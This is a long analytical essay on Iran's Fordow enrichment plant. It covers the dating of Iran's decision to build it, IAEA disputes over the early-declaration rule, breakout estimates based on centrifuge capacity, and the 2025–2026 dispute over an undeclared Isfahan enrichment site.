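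Iran could accept all of this and still defend its date. Its letter of October 2009 described Fordow as one of several "constructed and prepared centers" when the Atomic Energy Organization received it, so the cement could have been for a military shelter. Brannan thought it very likely that the work of June 2007 was for the enrichment plant, but he was inferring this from satellite images, which could show the cement but not what the builders meant to put behind it. He was less sure about the older tunnels, and suggested that the Atomic Energy Organization might have chosen the site from the many tunnels the military already had.

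### The claim that design began in 2006

The governments that gave the IAEA its detailed description of Fordow also said that design work on the plant had started in 2006. Designs for a centrifuge plant would be better evidence than construction work, which could have been for an ammunition store. They would still not quite prove a decision to build, since a government can pay for designs and then drop the project. In February 2010 the IAEA noted that Iran, by its own admission, was still bound by the early-declaration rule in 2006.

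At a briefing that month, Australia's delegation asked Herman Nackaerts, who directed the Agency's inspections in Iran, whether the date came from those same governments. He said it did, and that their information about the plant had proved correct, according to US Mission UNVIE's *Technical Briefing Signals Tougher Approach of New Director General* (2010), a leaked American cable from Vienna.

A source who describes a secret plant accurately probably has good access to the project and may well know when it began. Inspectors could check the layout by walking through the tunnels, but they had no similar way to check the start date.

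The website of Fordow, the village Iran named the plant after, also gave the year 2006. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009) reported this in *Waiting for Answers on Fordo*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, but warned that the website might not be trustworthy. The website also placed the plant south of Qom instead of north, so its date deserves little weight.

### The Agency's requests for drawings and designers

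In October 2009 the Agency asked Iran for dated engineering drawings of the plant and access to the people who drew them. The drawings could have shown when Iran designed the plant, and the designers could have explained what they were asked to design. On 6 November the Agency also asked Iran when it had decided to build a third enrichment plant, in addition to the two at Natanz.

Iran replied on 2 December that the location had been "a general area for passive defence contingency shelters" until Iran chose it for the plant in the second half of 2007. This reply dated the choice of site but not the decision to build a plant. Iran had already written that its Atomic Energy Organization asked for a site for a "contingency enrichment plant" and then received Fordow. The organization therefore wanted a plant before it had a site, but the date it received Fordow does not show how long before.

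On 16 December 2009, the IAEA told Iran that some of its answers were incomplete, asked again when it had decided to build the plant, and repeated its request to meet the companies that had designed and built it. The IAEA wrote again on 22 January 2010. In two letters in February, Iran replied that the IAEA was "not mandated to raise any question beyond the Safeguards Agreement". The IAEA answered that its questions were within the agreement and that it needed the information to check Iran's account.

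At the February briefing, Germany asked why Iran would not hand over the original design documents. Nackaerts could only say that Iran should offer some evidence that it had converted the site to nuclear use after mid-2007. In his June letter, which the IAEA circulated, Soltanieh also refused access to the design and construction companies, writing that neither the Safeguards Agreement nor the Subsidiary Arrangements provided for it.

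Soltanieh had a point about the companies, because Article 43 does not mention interviews with contractors. But Iran could have shown the drawings voluntarily, as it said it had done with the plant. It also could not dismiss the date as irrelevant, since it accepted that a different rule had applied before March 2007. Iran's refusal left only its own statements to support its date, though it does not prove that the drawings were from 2006.

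The two sides never agreed on when the project started, according to Albright, Pabian and Stricker's *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (2019).

### Porter's case for a later date

Gareth Porter made the main case against the American chronology in a series of articles for IPS in the autumn of 2009. He began with US officials' refusal to say when construction started. One of them told reporters on 25 September that construction "began even before" Iran dropped the early-declaration rule. IPS reported that the official declined three times during the same briefing to say when, and remarked that "these kinds of things are always a matter of degree".

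Brannan told Porter that in 2004 and 2005 the Fordow site resembled many other military tunnels and that the Iranian military had "hundreds of these". If so, the early digging did not show whether Iran planned to enrich uranium there. Porter was right about this on the evidence available at the time, and the institute agreed.

He also relied on a former US official who had read a summary of the intelligence and doubted that the government could prove Fordow was an enrichment plant. "I think they didn't have the goods on them," the former official said in Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up*. Inspectors found the cascade piping a month later, so this source was unreliable on how much the agencies knew.

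In early October, while Brannan was looking for images from 2006 to 2008, Porter wrote that they would support Iran if they showed that construction began only after March 2007. This was a fair test, but the images did not show that. Brannan's date range for the start of construction began nine months before the letter, and the Agency's images showed renewed work in 2006.

Porter, by contrast, argued in IPS's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* that American threats led Iran to stop giving early notice, and that Iran chose to build the plant afterwards. In the winter of 2006–07 the United States sent a second aircraft carrier group to the Persian Gulf, and on 27 March it began a large naval exercise there. Iran's letter followed two days later. On 3 April Hamidreza Taraghi, a senior figure in a party allied with the government, said Iran "should not volunteer information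 regarding our nuclear sites" because the Americans might misuse it.

Taraghi's remark is good evidence that fear of attack influenced the change of policy. But the naval exercise cannot have prompted the change, because Iran had already announced the cabinet's decision on 25 March. The threats also do not show whether the letter or the plant came first. Several months of American pressure could have persuaded Iran to start work on a protected plant in January 2007 just as easily as in July.

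### What the 2007 US intelligence estimate said

Porter's best evidence was the US intelligence estimate of November 2007, summarized in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007). Its judgment that covert enrichment work had probably not restarted by mid-2007 is hard to reconcile with the American officials' claim that construction began before Iran's letter.

Barzashka and Oelrich noticed the same conflict. They thought that either the United States had been unsure what Iran was building, or construction had started after the estimate. The first explanation fits the rest of the record better. Once analysts understood the site in 2009, they could re-examine older images and date the start of the project earlier.

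Porter also went beyond the estimate's wording when he wrote that it "makes it clear" that construction started long after Iran changed its policy. The agencies had written "probably", which they defined as a better than even chance, and they warned readers that such judgments are not facts or proof. Even if the full text did not mention a second plant, as Porter's source said, that shows only what the agencies knew by 31 October 2007, their cut-off date for new intelligence.

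*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013), a later history published by the CIA, gives more reason for caution. It describes how analysts had a nearly final draft in June 2007 when new intelligence forced them to reassess the whole subject. The council that produced the estimate was not sure it would quickly notice if Iran restarted its weapons program.

Treverton also found that intelligence chiefs were still repeating the main findings in early 2012, more than two years after Fordow became public. This gives Porter's argument only limited support, because those findings concerned whether Iran had decided to make a bomb and could be correct even if the analysts had misjudged one building site.

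### The Al Ghadir documents

The most detailed evidence came from the archive of Iranian nuclear documents that Israel seized in Tehran in early 2018. That May, *Qom Site Layout* (Albright and Pabian 2018) reported that a drawing from the archive matched the tunnel entrances at Fordow. David Albright and Frank Pabian published a full analysis with Andrea Stricker the following March. Albright and Stricker worked on it for the Institute for Science and International Security. Pabian was a retired satellite image specialist from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and had been a UN inspector in Iraq.

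The documents concern a project called Al Ghadir. It belonged to the Amad Plan, which was Iran's nuclear weapons program until 2003. Albright and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence that link it to Fordow:

- A photograph labeled with the project's name shows support buildings under construction. The authors matched them to buildings at Fordow and dated the picture to 2004 or earlier.
- Plans of the tunnels include a hall 250 meters long and 13 meters wide. When the authors laid the plans over a satellite image, the entrances lined up with those at Fordow.
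- Drawings show ways of fitting centrifuges into the hall. One has 18 cascades, two more than Iran declared in 2009. The authors estimate that they would hold 3,024 centrifuges, almost the same total as in the declared plant.
- A schedule from the first half of 2002 lists a centrifuge plant that Iran planned to build between September 2001 and March 2004. Work on it had not begun, although the planners had expected it to be 10% complete by then.

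The schedule fits the Agency's images, which show the first construction at the site in 2002. If the documents are genuine, Iran was planning to put centrifuges in the early tunnel around the time the digging began, rather than later converting an ordinary military shelter. This conclusion reversed the institute's 2009 suspicion and removed one of Porter's main arguments.

The archive drawings also weaken an argument that Soltanieh made at the February 2010 briefing. An inspector had remarked that one of the tunnels was not correctly configured for centrifuges, and Soltanieh called this proof that Iran had dug it for something else. The drawings show that the planners were still comparing halls of different widths, so a tunnel that fitted the final design badly could have come from an earlier version of the same project.

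However, the archive reached the public through Israel, which has an interest in showing that Iran lied. Albright and colleagues relied on Israeli officials for some of the dates, including the claim that all the tunnel drawings predate about 2004. The match between the drawings and the entrances is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by 2018 anyone could see the entrances in satellite images and draw a plan to fit. The photograph is harder to dismiss, since someone apparently took it on the ground while the buildings were unfinished.

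Iran continues to deny that it ever designed the plant to make anything except low-enriched uranium, according to *Summary of Report* (2019), a shorter version of the study from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington group strongly critical of Iran. That denial covers only what the plant would produce and does not explain plans to install centrifuges at Fordow several years before Iran says it chose the site.

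### Whether the plant was decided on once or twice

Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran's 2007 date was "deliberately false". Judging by the archive, Iran did mislead the Agency about the site's history. But the documents do not settle when Iran made the decision that Code 3.1 covers, because they may be about an earlier one.

The 2002 schedule implies that Iran had approved the plant by about September 2001. The 180-day rule still applied then, so Iran could argue that the original decision fell outside the early-declaration rule. That argument would help Iran little if the project was still active when Iran accepted the early-declaration rule in 2003, because the rule's later deadlines would have required a report on the unfinished plant.

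Work on the project may not have continued for long, however. The archive does not show what happened to the plant after Iran reorganized its weapons program in late 2003, and satellite images show little progress in 2004 and 2005. This pause is consistent with the American judgment that covert enrichment work stopped in 2003. If Iran abandoned the plant then, its later decision to revive it under the Atomic Energy Organization is the one that matters.

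Nobody outside Iran has a document that dates the revival. According to Albright and colleagues, one government has a cascade drawing for Fordow that is reportedly from 2007. They mention it because it seems to show a plant for low-enriched uranium, and they suspect Iran may have prepared it as a cover story. The drawing does little to date the revival, since 2007 includes three months before Iran's letter and nine months after it. *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, still describes the date of the decision as unclear.

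Iran most likely decided to build the plant in 2006 or the first weeks of 2007. The Agency's images show builders back at the site in 2006, and governments that were right about the plant's design also said design work started that year. If Iran already had plans for a centrifuge hall in the tunnel, it is much less plausible that the builders were finishing a shelter, though in 2009 it was still reasonable to argue that they might have been. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization may well have formally received the site in the second half of 2007, as Iran says, but a handover between two government bodies does not change when the early-declaration rule required Iran to declare the plant.

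## What the plant was for and whether it was meant to stay secret

The date of Iran's decision to build Fordow shows how late its letter was, but the seriousness of the concealment depends on what the plant was for. If Iran wanted a backup plant for making reactor fuel, it gave late notice of a facility that its Safeguards Agreement allowed. If it wanted to make uranium for weapons there without inspectors knowing, it was preparing to break its central promise under the NPT. Code 3.1 sets the same deadline in both cases, so the Agency can ask for a report without first having to prove what a government intends.

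The United States based its argument about the plant's purpose mainly on its size. An official at the White House briefing said that 3,000 centrifuges were too few to make commercial sense but the right number for "a bomb or two a year". The U.S. State Department told its embassies that the plant could not regularly refuel a power reactor.

### How much enrichment 3,000 centrifuges can do

A plant's output is measured in separative work units (SWU). The operator starts with a quantity of uranium, the feed, and divides it into a small amount of enriched product and a larger amount of depleted waste, called tails. Energy Education's *Separative work unit*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives the formula for the work this takes:

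SWU = P × V(xP) + T × V(xT) − F × V(xF)

V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and xP, xT and xF are the shares of uranium-235 in each. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and increases as the share of either one rises above half.

Suppose an operator wants to make 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235), leaving 0.3% in the tails. The amount of uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out, so the operator needs about 218 kg of feed and ends up with 217 kg of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The work is 1.758 + (217 × 5.771) − (218 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU.

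For planning purposes, the IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. That is about 28 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which takes roughly 5,400 SWU to make from natural uranium. Starting from the 3.5% uranium Iran was making at Natanz would take 54 SWU per kilogram, or about 1,500 SWU per bomb, if the tails were as rich as natural uranium. Almost three quarters of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium is fit for a power reactor, because the operator has already discarded most of the material.

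Fueling a reactor takes far more enrichment work than making a bomb because it requires far more uranium. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts the work needed for a year's fuel for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor at about 140,000 separative work units (SWU).

The least certain number is the output of one IR-1 centrifuge. Pollack collected 33 published estimates in Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010). The earliest, from March 2003, was 7 to 15 SWU a year. By late 2009 analysts working from inspection data put actual performance between 0.44 and 1.5, but Salehi had given 2.1. Later estimates fall inside the analysts' range. The US government used 0.9 to 1.0 when it assessed Iran's program before the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran used 0.66, according to the Washington Institute. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) gives about 0.8.

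| SWU per centrifuge per year | Output of 3,000 centrifuges | Time to make one year's fuel for a large reactor | Time to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium | Time to make one bomb's worth from 3.5% uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1,320 SWU | 106 years | 4.1 years | 14 months |
| 0.9 | 2,700 SWU | 52 years | 2 years | 7 months |
| 1.5 | 4,500 SWU | 31 years | 14 months | 4 months |
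| 2.1 | 6,300 SWU | 22 years | 10 months | 3 months |

The American claim about fuel holds in every row of the table. At 0.9 SWU per machine a year, Fordow would have taken about 19 years to produce one year's fuel for even the Darkhovin power plant, which Iran described as a 360-megawatt reactor.

But a plant that makes no economic sense is not necessarily a weapons plant. Natanz was also too small to be economic. The 50,000 centrifuges Iran planned there would have produced 45,000 SWU a year at the same rate, about a third of what one large reactor needs. In Nuclear Engineering International, Barzashka and Oelrich pointed out that Iran's program was not commercial even if it was entirely civilian. The government was paying extra for independence and prestige when it could have bought enrichment more cheaply abroad.

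### Whether it could make "a bomb or two a year"

At 0.9 SWU per machine, Fordow would have taken two years to make enough uranium for one bomb from natural feed. The White House's estimate of its output was two to four times higher.

Different assumptions bring the two closer. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) assumed only 16 kg of highly enriched uranium per bomb, which cuts the work to about 3,200 SWU. Even so, each centrifuge would have had to produce about twice what Iran Watch thought Iran was getting at Natanz to make one bomb a year, and about four times the Natanz output to make two. An operator with plenty of uranium can also save work by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. Raising the tails from 0.3% to 0.5% cuts the work per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from 193 SWU to 154, but requires nearly twice as much feed.

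The independent experts disagreed sharply. Barzashka and Oelrich used 0.44 SWU per machine and concluded that the plant was too small either for a weapons program or for making fuel. They estimated that making one bomb's worth would take more than 3.4 years from natural uranium and about a year from reactor-grade uranium. Either would give the Agency ample time to notice missing material.

Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, replied that making a bomb from natural uranium would take roughly one year. They expected new machines to produce 1.0 to 1.5 SWU and assumed 0.5% tails, which gives 20 to 30 kg of weapons uranium a year.

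*Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow* (2009) also tested the lower estimate against production at Natanz. At 0.44 SWU each, the 3,936 centrifuges running there should have made about 704 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride a year, but they were making about 996 kg. That implies about 0.62 SWU per machine, and probably more, since some machines were likely to be broken or idle. The estimate of 0.44 was therefore too low, though 1.5 also looks high in light of the later figures.

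Barzashka and Oelrich had a stronger argument about the amount of uranium. Barzashka's *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow* defended using the Agency's larger quantity because a bomb that needs less uranium needs a more sophisticated design. Any time Iran saved on enrichment would have gone into design and, almost certainly, a test that everyone would detect.

The White House figure is most plausible if Iran had started from 3.5% uranium, because 2,700 SWU a year would then be enough for nearly two bombs annually. But one bomb would have used about 890 kg of such uranium. The IAEA reported that Natanz had produced 1,763 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride by the end of October 2009. This contained about 1,190 kg of uranium, enough for one bomb, and inspectors monitored it with seals and cameras. Albright and Brannan doubted that the White House had this route in mind, because few people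 thought Iran could remove the material unnoticed.

A secret plant running on natural uranium would not have drawn on the Natanz stockpile, but it would still have needed feed. One bomb takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium in the form of gas, which fits into a single standard shipping cylinder. Iran's conversion plant at Isfahan had made 366 tonnes, all of it subject to inspection. Iran would have had to divert some of it or build a second conversion plant in secret. Barzashka and Oelrich thought the government was unlikely to try because it had kept its earlier secrets so badly. The officials at the White House briefing mentioned other sites that supplied Fordow with materials and equipment but did not identify a secret conversion plant.

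The two years the plant would need to make a bomb is far too long with inspectors present, but a government that believed nobody knew about the plant could wait that long. The argument from size is therefore only as strong as the evidence that Iran meant to keep the plant hidden.

After September 2009, Iran could no longer use Fordow in secret, and the plant became as unattractive a place to make a bomb as Natanz. Albright and Brannan saw an exception if Iran decided to make a bomb openly, because a plant deep in a mountain could survive an air attack that would probably destroy Natanz.

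### Whether it made sense as a backup

Iran called Fordow both a pilot plant and a backup for Natanz. Barzashka and Oelrich reported that Salehi preferred "semi-industrial", a stage between pilot and industrial. "Pilot" fits poorly because Iran already had a pilot plant at Natanz for testing centrifuges, and it did not give Fordow a research role until a year later.

The backup explanation fits the plant's size better. On 2 November 2009, Iran was feeding uranium into 3,936 centrifuges at Natanz, so 3,000 machines at Fordow could have replaced about three quarters of its working capacity. *The Revelation of Fordow+10*, Barzashka's article for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the plant's low capacity undermines this explanation too. That is true only if Fordow was supposed to replace Natanz as Iran planned it, rather than as it existed at the time.

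A bigger difficulty is that Fordow depended on Natanz, the plant it was meant to replace. Iran told the Agency that it would assemble Fordow's centrifuges and decontaminate Fordow's equipment at Natanz. After an attack on Natanz, Fordow could have kept running the centrifuges it had, but Iran would have struggled to replace those that broke unless it had prepared another workshop.

Barzashka and Oelrich examined the Iranian suggestion that Fordow would also deter an attack on Natanz. They argued that a protected plant could do this only if it too could make bomb material, because other governments threatened Natanz over that ability and not over its ability to make fuel. Iran might then have sized Fordow around a weapons capability even if it never planned to use it, so a plant of "the right size" for a bomb does not show which motive Iran had.

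Barzashka and Oelrich thought Fordow made most sense as one of several small, buried plants. In FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow*, Oelrich wrote that it might be one of a group of secret plants, and the only one discovered. Days after they published this idea, Iran announced ten new enrichment plants, which they took as support. Later evidence has been weaker, because Iran gave the Agency no details of the sites, and in August 2011 the head of its nuclear program reportedly said Iran would not need new plants for two years.

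### What Iran told the Agency between 2009 and 2012

Iran repeatedly changed the plant's declared purpose. The table is based on the IAEA's November 2011 report and an earlier one reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010).

| Date of declaration | Declared purpose | Planned layout |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Enrichment up to 5% | 16 cascades for production |
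| September 2010 | Enrichment up to 5%, and research | 12 cascades for production and 4 for research |
| June 2011 | Enrichment up to 20%, and research | Production to begin in 4 cascades of 174 centrifuges, linked in pairs |

Iran said it needed uranium enriched to 20% to make fuel for the Tehran research reactor, and it had been producing some at the Natanz pilot plant since February 2010. In 2011 it planned to triple production at Fordow and then stop producing it at Natanz. In October it moved a cylinder of low-enriched uranium to Fordow, where inspectors found two complete cascades and part of a third. Iran was enriching uranium to 20% there by January 2012, when it revised the declaration again to cover enrichment to both 5% and 20%.

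For the first time, the plant had a civilian use that suited its size, because a 5-megawatt research reactor needs little fuel. But 20% uranium is much closer to weapons grade. Enriching enough of it for one bomb takes about 290 SWU if the tails are left at 3.5%. A full Fordow plant could do that much work in about six weeks, not counting the time to rearrange its cascades. Iran did not yet have enough 20% uranium for this, as Natanz had produced only about a third of the required amount by mid-September 2011.

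Fordow's new purpose does not prove that Iran lied in 2009, since Iran began enriching to 20% only in 2010 and declared each change at Fordow before starting production there. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Fordow was a backup. Once Iran stopped making 20% uranium at Natanz, Fordow would be the main source, with no backup of its own. Iran was moving its most sensitive work to its best-protected site, which made sense if it feared an attack but would also alarm anyone who feared an Iranian bomb.

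The Agency kept asking what Iran had originally wanted the plant for. In a letter of 16 November 2010, Iran replied that the Agency should treat Iran's statements on the subject "as a fact". Soltanieh had told the Iranian news agency ISNA a year earlier that the inspection confirmed everything Iran had said about Fordow, according to a US cable published by Scoop. Inspectors had confirmed the layout, but the same pipes and centrifuges could serve a civilian or military purpose. Ford complained that the Agency had accepted a "pretense" by using Iran's name for the site, the Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant. That was unfair, since the Agency also said in the report he was criticizing that it still had questions about the plant's purpose.

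### Whether Iran meant to declare it

Officials at the White House briefing said they had information that Iran began the plant "with the intent that it be secret". They did not publish that information, so outsiders have to judge Iran's intent from the circumstances.

Iran might have chosen the mountain site either to hide a bomb factory or to protect a backup plant. The tunnels were on a Revolutionary Guard base, which kept visitors away, but the base also had surface-to-air missiles, which Salehi openly described as part of the plant's defense.

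The small number of people who knew about the plant is stronger evidence. According to the State Department cable, the Atomic Energy Organization managed the site, but only its most senior officials were aware of it. Hiding the plant from most of the organization's staff goes well beyond what air defense requires, but it could have been a precaution against spies who might pass the location to Israel. The cable also comes from one of Iran's accusers, and no independent source has confirmed its claim about who knew.

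Iran disclosed the plant in its letter of 21 September, when it probably knew that others had found it. Pollack made this point by titling his Arms Control Wonk post after "modified limited hangout", a phrase from the Watergate tapes that Nixon's aides used for admitting part of a story to protect the rest. The letter's brevity fits that description. But the letter doesn't show what Iran would have done if nobody had found the plant.

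The Al Ghadir documents are the best evidence that the plant was originally meant for weapons, since they describe a plant that would produce enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. But Iran may have had a different purpose when it revived the project.

Iran very probably meant to hide the plant until it was nearly finished, as its reading of the 180-day rule allowed. Whether it would then have declared the plant is much less clear. If Iran had brought in uranium without telling the Agency, its explanation that the plant was for fuel would no longer have been credible. But the plant became public more than nine months before even the earliest deadline under the 180-day rule, so Iran never had to decide in secret whether to declare it.

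## The same rule in dispute from 2010 to 2026

After Fordow became public, Iran and the Agency never agreed on which version of Code 3.1 applied. The UN Security Council overrode Iran's objections in 2010, and the 2015 nuclear deal made the question moot for about five years, until Iran reopened it in 2021. In June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have still not seen.

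### The Security Council's order of June 2010

On 9 June 2010 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1929 (2010)*, which imposed a fourth round of sanctions on Iran and ordered it to comply "fully and without qualification" with its Safeguards Agreement, including by applying the modified Code 3.1. Twelve members voted in favor, Brazil and Turkey voted against, and Lebanon abstained. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010), all three argued that sanctions were a failure of diplomacy and that the Tehran Declaration, a fuel deal Brazil and Turkey had just agreed with Iran, could do more good. As in the Board's vote the previous November, the objections were mainly about diplomacy, not Code 3.1.

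The order gave the early-declaration rule a second legal basis. Until then, the Agency had relied on Iran's 2003 letter and on Article 39 of the Safeguards Agreement. Iran now had to follow the rule even if Joyner was right that the Subsidiary Arrangements were not binding, and even if Iran had validly gone back to the 180-day rule in 2007.

The Council also took the Agency's side in the older argument. According to South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*, Council resolutions in 2008 and 2010 stated that Iran could not change the code on its own. These statements do not amount to a court ruling, since the Council is a political body and heard no legal case from either side.

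Iran regarded the Council's resolutions as illegal, and in May 2012 the Agency reported that Iran was still not applying the rule despite the order.

### How the 2015 deal set the dispute aside

Iran reached a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States on 14 July 2015. It accepted limits on its program in return for relief from sanctions. It also agreed to apply the modified Code 3.1 and, provisionally, the Additional Protocol. The limits took effect on 16 January 2016.

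Iran agreed not to enrich uranium or keep any nuclear material at Fordow for 15 years. It could leave 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges in one wing of the plant, and it had to turn the site into a research center.

Under the deal, neither side had to admit that it had been wrong about 2007. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the text agreed by Iran and the E3/EU+3 (the six governments and the European Union), introduces the parties' commitments as "voluntary measures". It also puts the modified code in the same section as the Additional Protocol, which Iran had never ratified. The Agency could regard Iran as returning to a duty it had accepted in 2003, while Iran could regard the rule as a concession that would last only as long as the deal.

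Six days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and provided for ending the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran. The 2010 order to apply the early-declaration rule therefore lapsed when the deal took effect. This made little difference while Iran was applying the rule anyway, but if Iran stopped, the Agency would again have to rely on Article 39.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. A year later Iran began abandoning its commitments in stages, and in November 2019 it resumed enrichment at Fordow. On 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying out the deal altogether, including the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1.

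The IAEA gave the same answer as in 2007. It told Iran many times that the rule was a legal obligation, and it cited Article 39 again in February 2024, as it later reported. Iran replied that it was applying the 180-day rule, according to FDD's *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024).

Iran had a better political excuse for dropping the early-declaration rule in 2021 than in 2007, because the United States had abandoned the 2015 deal first. But that excuse applies only to what Iran promised in the deal. Iran had accepted the rule twelve years before the deal, in an exchange of letters with the Agency, and the Agency had not broken any promise. The American withdrawal could at most return Iran and the Agency to their dispute before July 2015 over whether Iran had been free to drop the rule.

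### Reactors announced without design information

Iran was soon planning new reactors in public without sending the Agency their designs. In June 2023 the website of its Atomic Energy Organization showed that Iran had chosen locations for several power reactors and a research reactor. In November the organization's head, Mohammad Eslami, said that excavation for the main building of the IR-360 reactor would begin "in the coming days". The organization also announced on its website the start of construction on a group of power plants called Iran Hormoz. In December the Agency saw from satellite images that workers had broken ground for the IR-360, near Darkhovin.

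The IAEA found that Iran's refusal to apply the modified code had kept the agency from receiving early design information on any of these reactors. In June 2026 the IAEA wrote that this "significantly obstructs" its ability to check the new sites and to give assurance that Iran's program is peaceful.

Under the early-declaration rule, Iran owed preliminary information on the IR-360 by November 2023 at the latest, because the reactor had almost certainly been authorized by the time Eslami announced the excavation. Under the 180-day rule, Iran owed nothing until about six months before the first fuel arrived, and the fuel was probably years away.

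However, Iran had sent the Agency preliminary information in September 2009 on a 360-megawatt plant at Darkhovin. It has also declared a power plant there called Karun, which is in the early stages of construction. The Agency does not explain in its 2026 reports how the IR-360 relates to either plant. If the IR-360 is a later version of the 2009 project, Iran did tell the Agency about the reactor but failed to send the fuller information that the modified code requires as a design develops.

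These reactors were not secret, so the harm was mostly to the Agency's planning. Andrea Stricker of FDD was more worried about the precedent. She and her colleague Anthony Ruggiero wanted the Board to censure Iran, and FDD warned that Iran would otherwise feel free to build enrichment plants in secret. It pointed to a site deep under a mountain near Natanz, which at least one Western intelligence agency reportedly suspected was such a plant. The agency was unnamed, so this is weak evidence about the site, but Fordow had already shown that the 180-day rule left room for secret construction.

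### The Isfahan enrichment plant

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. A week later Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, identified the location as Isfahan (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Chief Identifies Isfahan as Iran's Planned Uranium Enrichment Site*).

According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran also wrote to the Agency on 12 June that it "intends to establish a new enrichment facility" at the site of its Nuclear Reactors Fuel Company, and that inspectors could examine the Design Information Questionnaire at the plant. The Agency replied the same day that it would come on 13 June to examine the design and check the building against it, and Iran agreed. Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June, and the Agency canceled the visit.

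The two declarations have a good deal in common:

| | Fordow | Isfahan |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's letter | 21 September 2009 | 12 June 2025 |
| Iran's wording | It had "decided to construct" a plant | It "intends to establish" a plant |
| Probable reason for the timing | Iran had learned that others knew of the site | The Board's finding against Iran that day |
| Location in the letter | Apparently none | The fuel company's site |
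| Design information | Preliminary questionnaire within a month | Available at the plant, but the Agency has not seen it |
| First inspection | After 35 days | None after 17 months |
| Nuclear material in the plant | None when inspectors arrived | Unknown |

Iran's declaration of the Isfahan site looked like the better one at first, because Iran gave the site's name and rough location and accepted an inspection on one day's notice.

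Iran's letter was almost certainly late under the early-declaration rule, which required notice on the day Iran decided to build the plant. The letter's wording suggests that Iran decided on 12 June, in answer to the Board, which would make the notice on time. But the offer that came with the letter does not fit that date, because Iran already had a questionnaire ready at the plant, and an enrichment plant takes longer than a day to design. Nobody can say how late the notice was until the Agency sees the documents and the building.

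Whether Iran complied with the 180-day rule is less certain here than it was for Fordow. If the 180 days began with the letter, the rule allowed Iran to bring uranium into the plant from 9 December 2025. If uranium arrived earlier, Iran broke even the rule it says it follows. On a stricter reading, the rule requires design information, and an offer to show a questionnaire does not count once Iran has withdrawn it. The 180 days would then not have begun, and Iran could not lawfully bring in uranium until it had delivered the design information and waited 180 days.

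In 2009 inspectors could at least establish that Fordow was empty, but at Isfahan only Iran knows whether the event that sets the deadline has already happened. The Agency changed the rule in 1992 because of this weakness.

### What the Agency knows about the Isfahan plant

The Agency asked again on 6 February 2026 to see the plant and its design. Iran answered the same day that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". This was the first time it had told the Agency that the attacks involved the plant, but it did not say whether there was uranium inside. On 18 February the Agency offered to examine the design at the Atomic Energy Organization's headquarters in Tehran if Iran did not want inspectors at the site.

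The offer weakens Iran's argument that the attacks have made normal inspections impossible, because officials can show inspectors a form in an office even if damage or unexploded bombs keep people out of a tunnel.

In its February report, the Agency wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location, whether it was operating or whether it contained nuclear material. In June it still could not locate the plant. By November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the Agency was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the design, and it still did not know the exact location or whether there was nuclear material inside.

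Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a network of tunnels at Isfahan. The Agency knows that Iran kept uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in tunnels there before the war. In February it reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, and in November it repeated this and asked for access to count the material. In the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), Kelsey Davenport and Shagheyegh Chris Rostampour presume that the Agency fears Iran is moving some of the stockpile closer to the new plant.

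An enrichment plant near that stockpile would matter much more than Fordow did in 2009. The Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. Enriching it to 90% takes about 2.2 SWU per kilogram of product if the operator leaves 20% uranium-235 in the tails, or roughly 62 SWU for one bomb. At 0.9 SWU per machine a year, the 3,000 centrifuges Iran planned for Fordow could do that in little more than a week, not counting the time to prepare the cascades. Starting from natural uranium, they would need about two years. One bomb would use about 49 kg of the stockpile, so Iran would have enough for nine bombs.

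Nobody has shown that the Isfahan plant has any centrifuges. But Davenport, writing for the Arms Control Association in December 2025, thought some of Iran's centrifuges had probably survived the attacks, possibly at this plant. Even two cascades of 174 old centrifuges each, the arrangement Iran used at Fordow in 2011, could make enough enriched uranium for a bomb in about ten weeks.

### What happened to Fordow

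By the summer of 2025 Fordow was enriching uranium to 5%, 20% and 60%. Inspectors last visited on 10 June. Two days later, on the day of the Board's finding, Iran told the Agency in another letter that it would replace the IR-1 centrifuges in six of the plant's cascades with the newer IR-6. It also planned to make more 20% uranium there.

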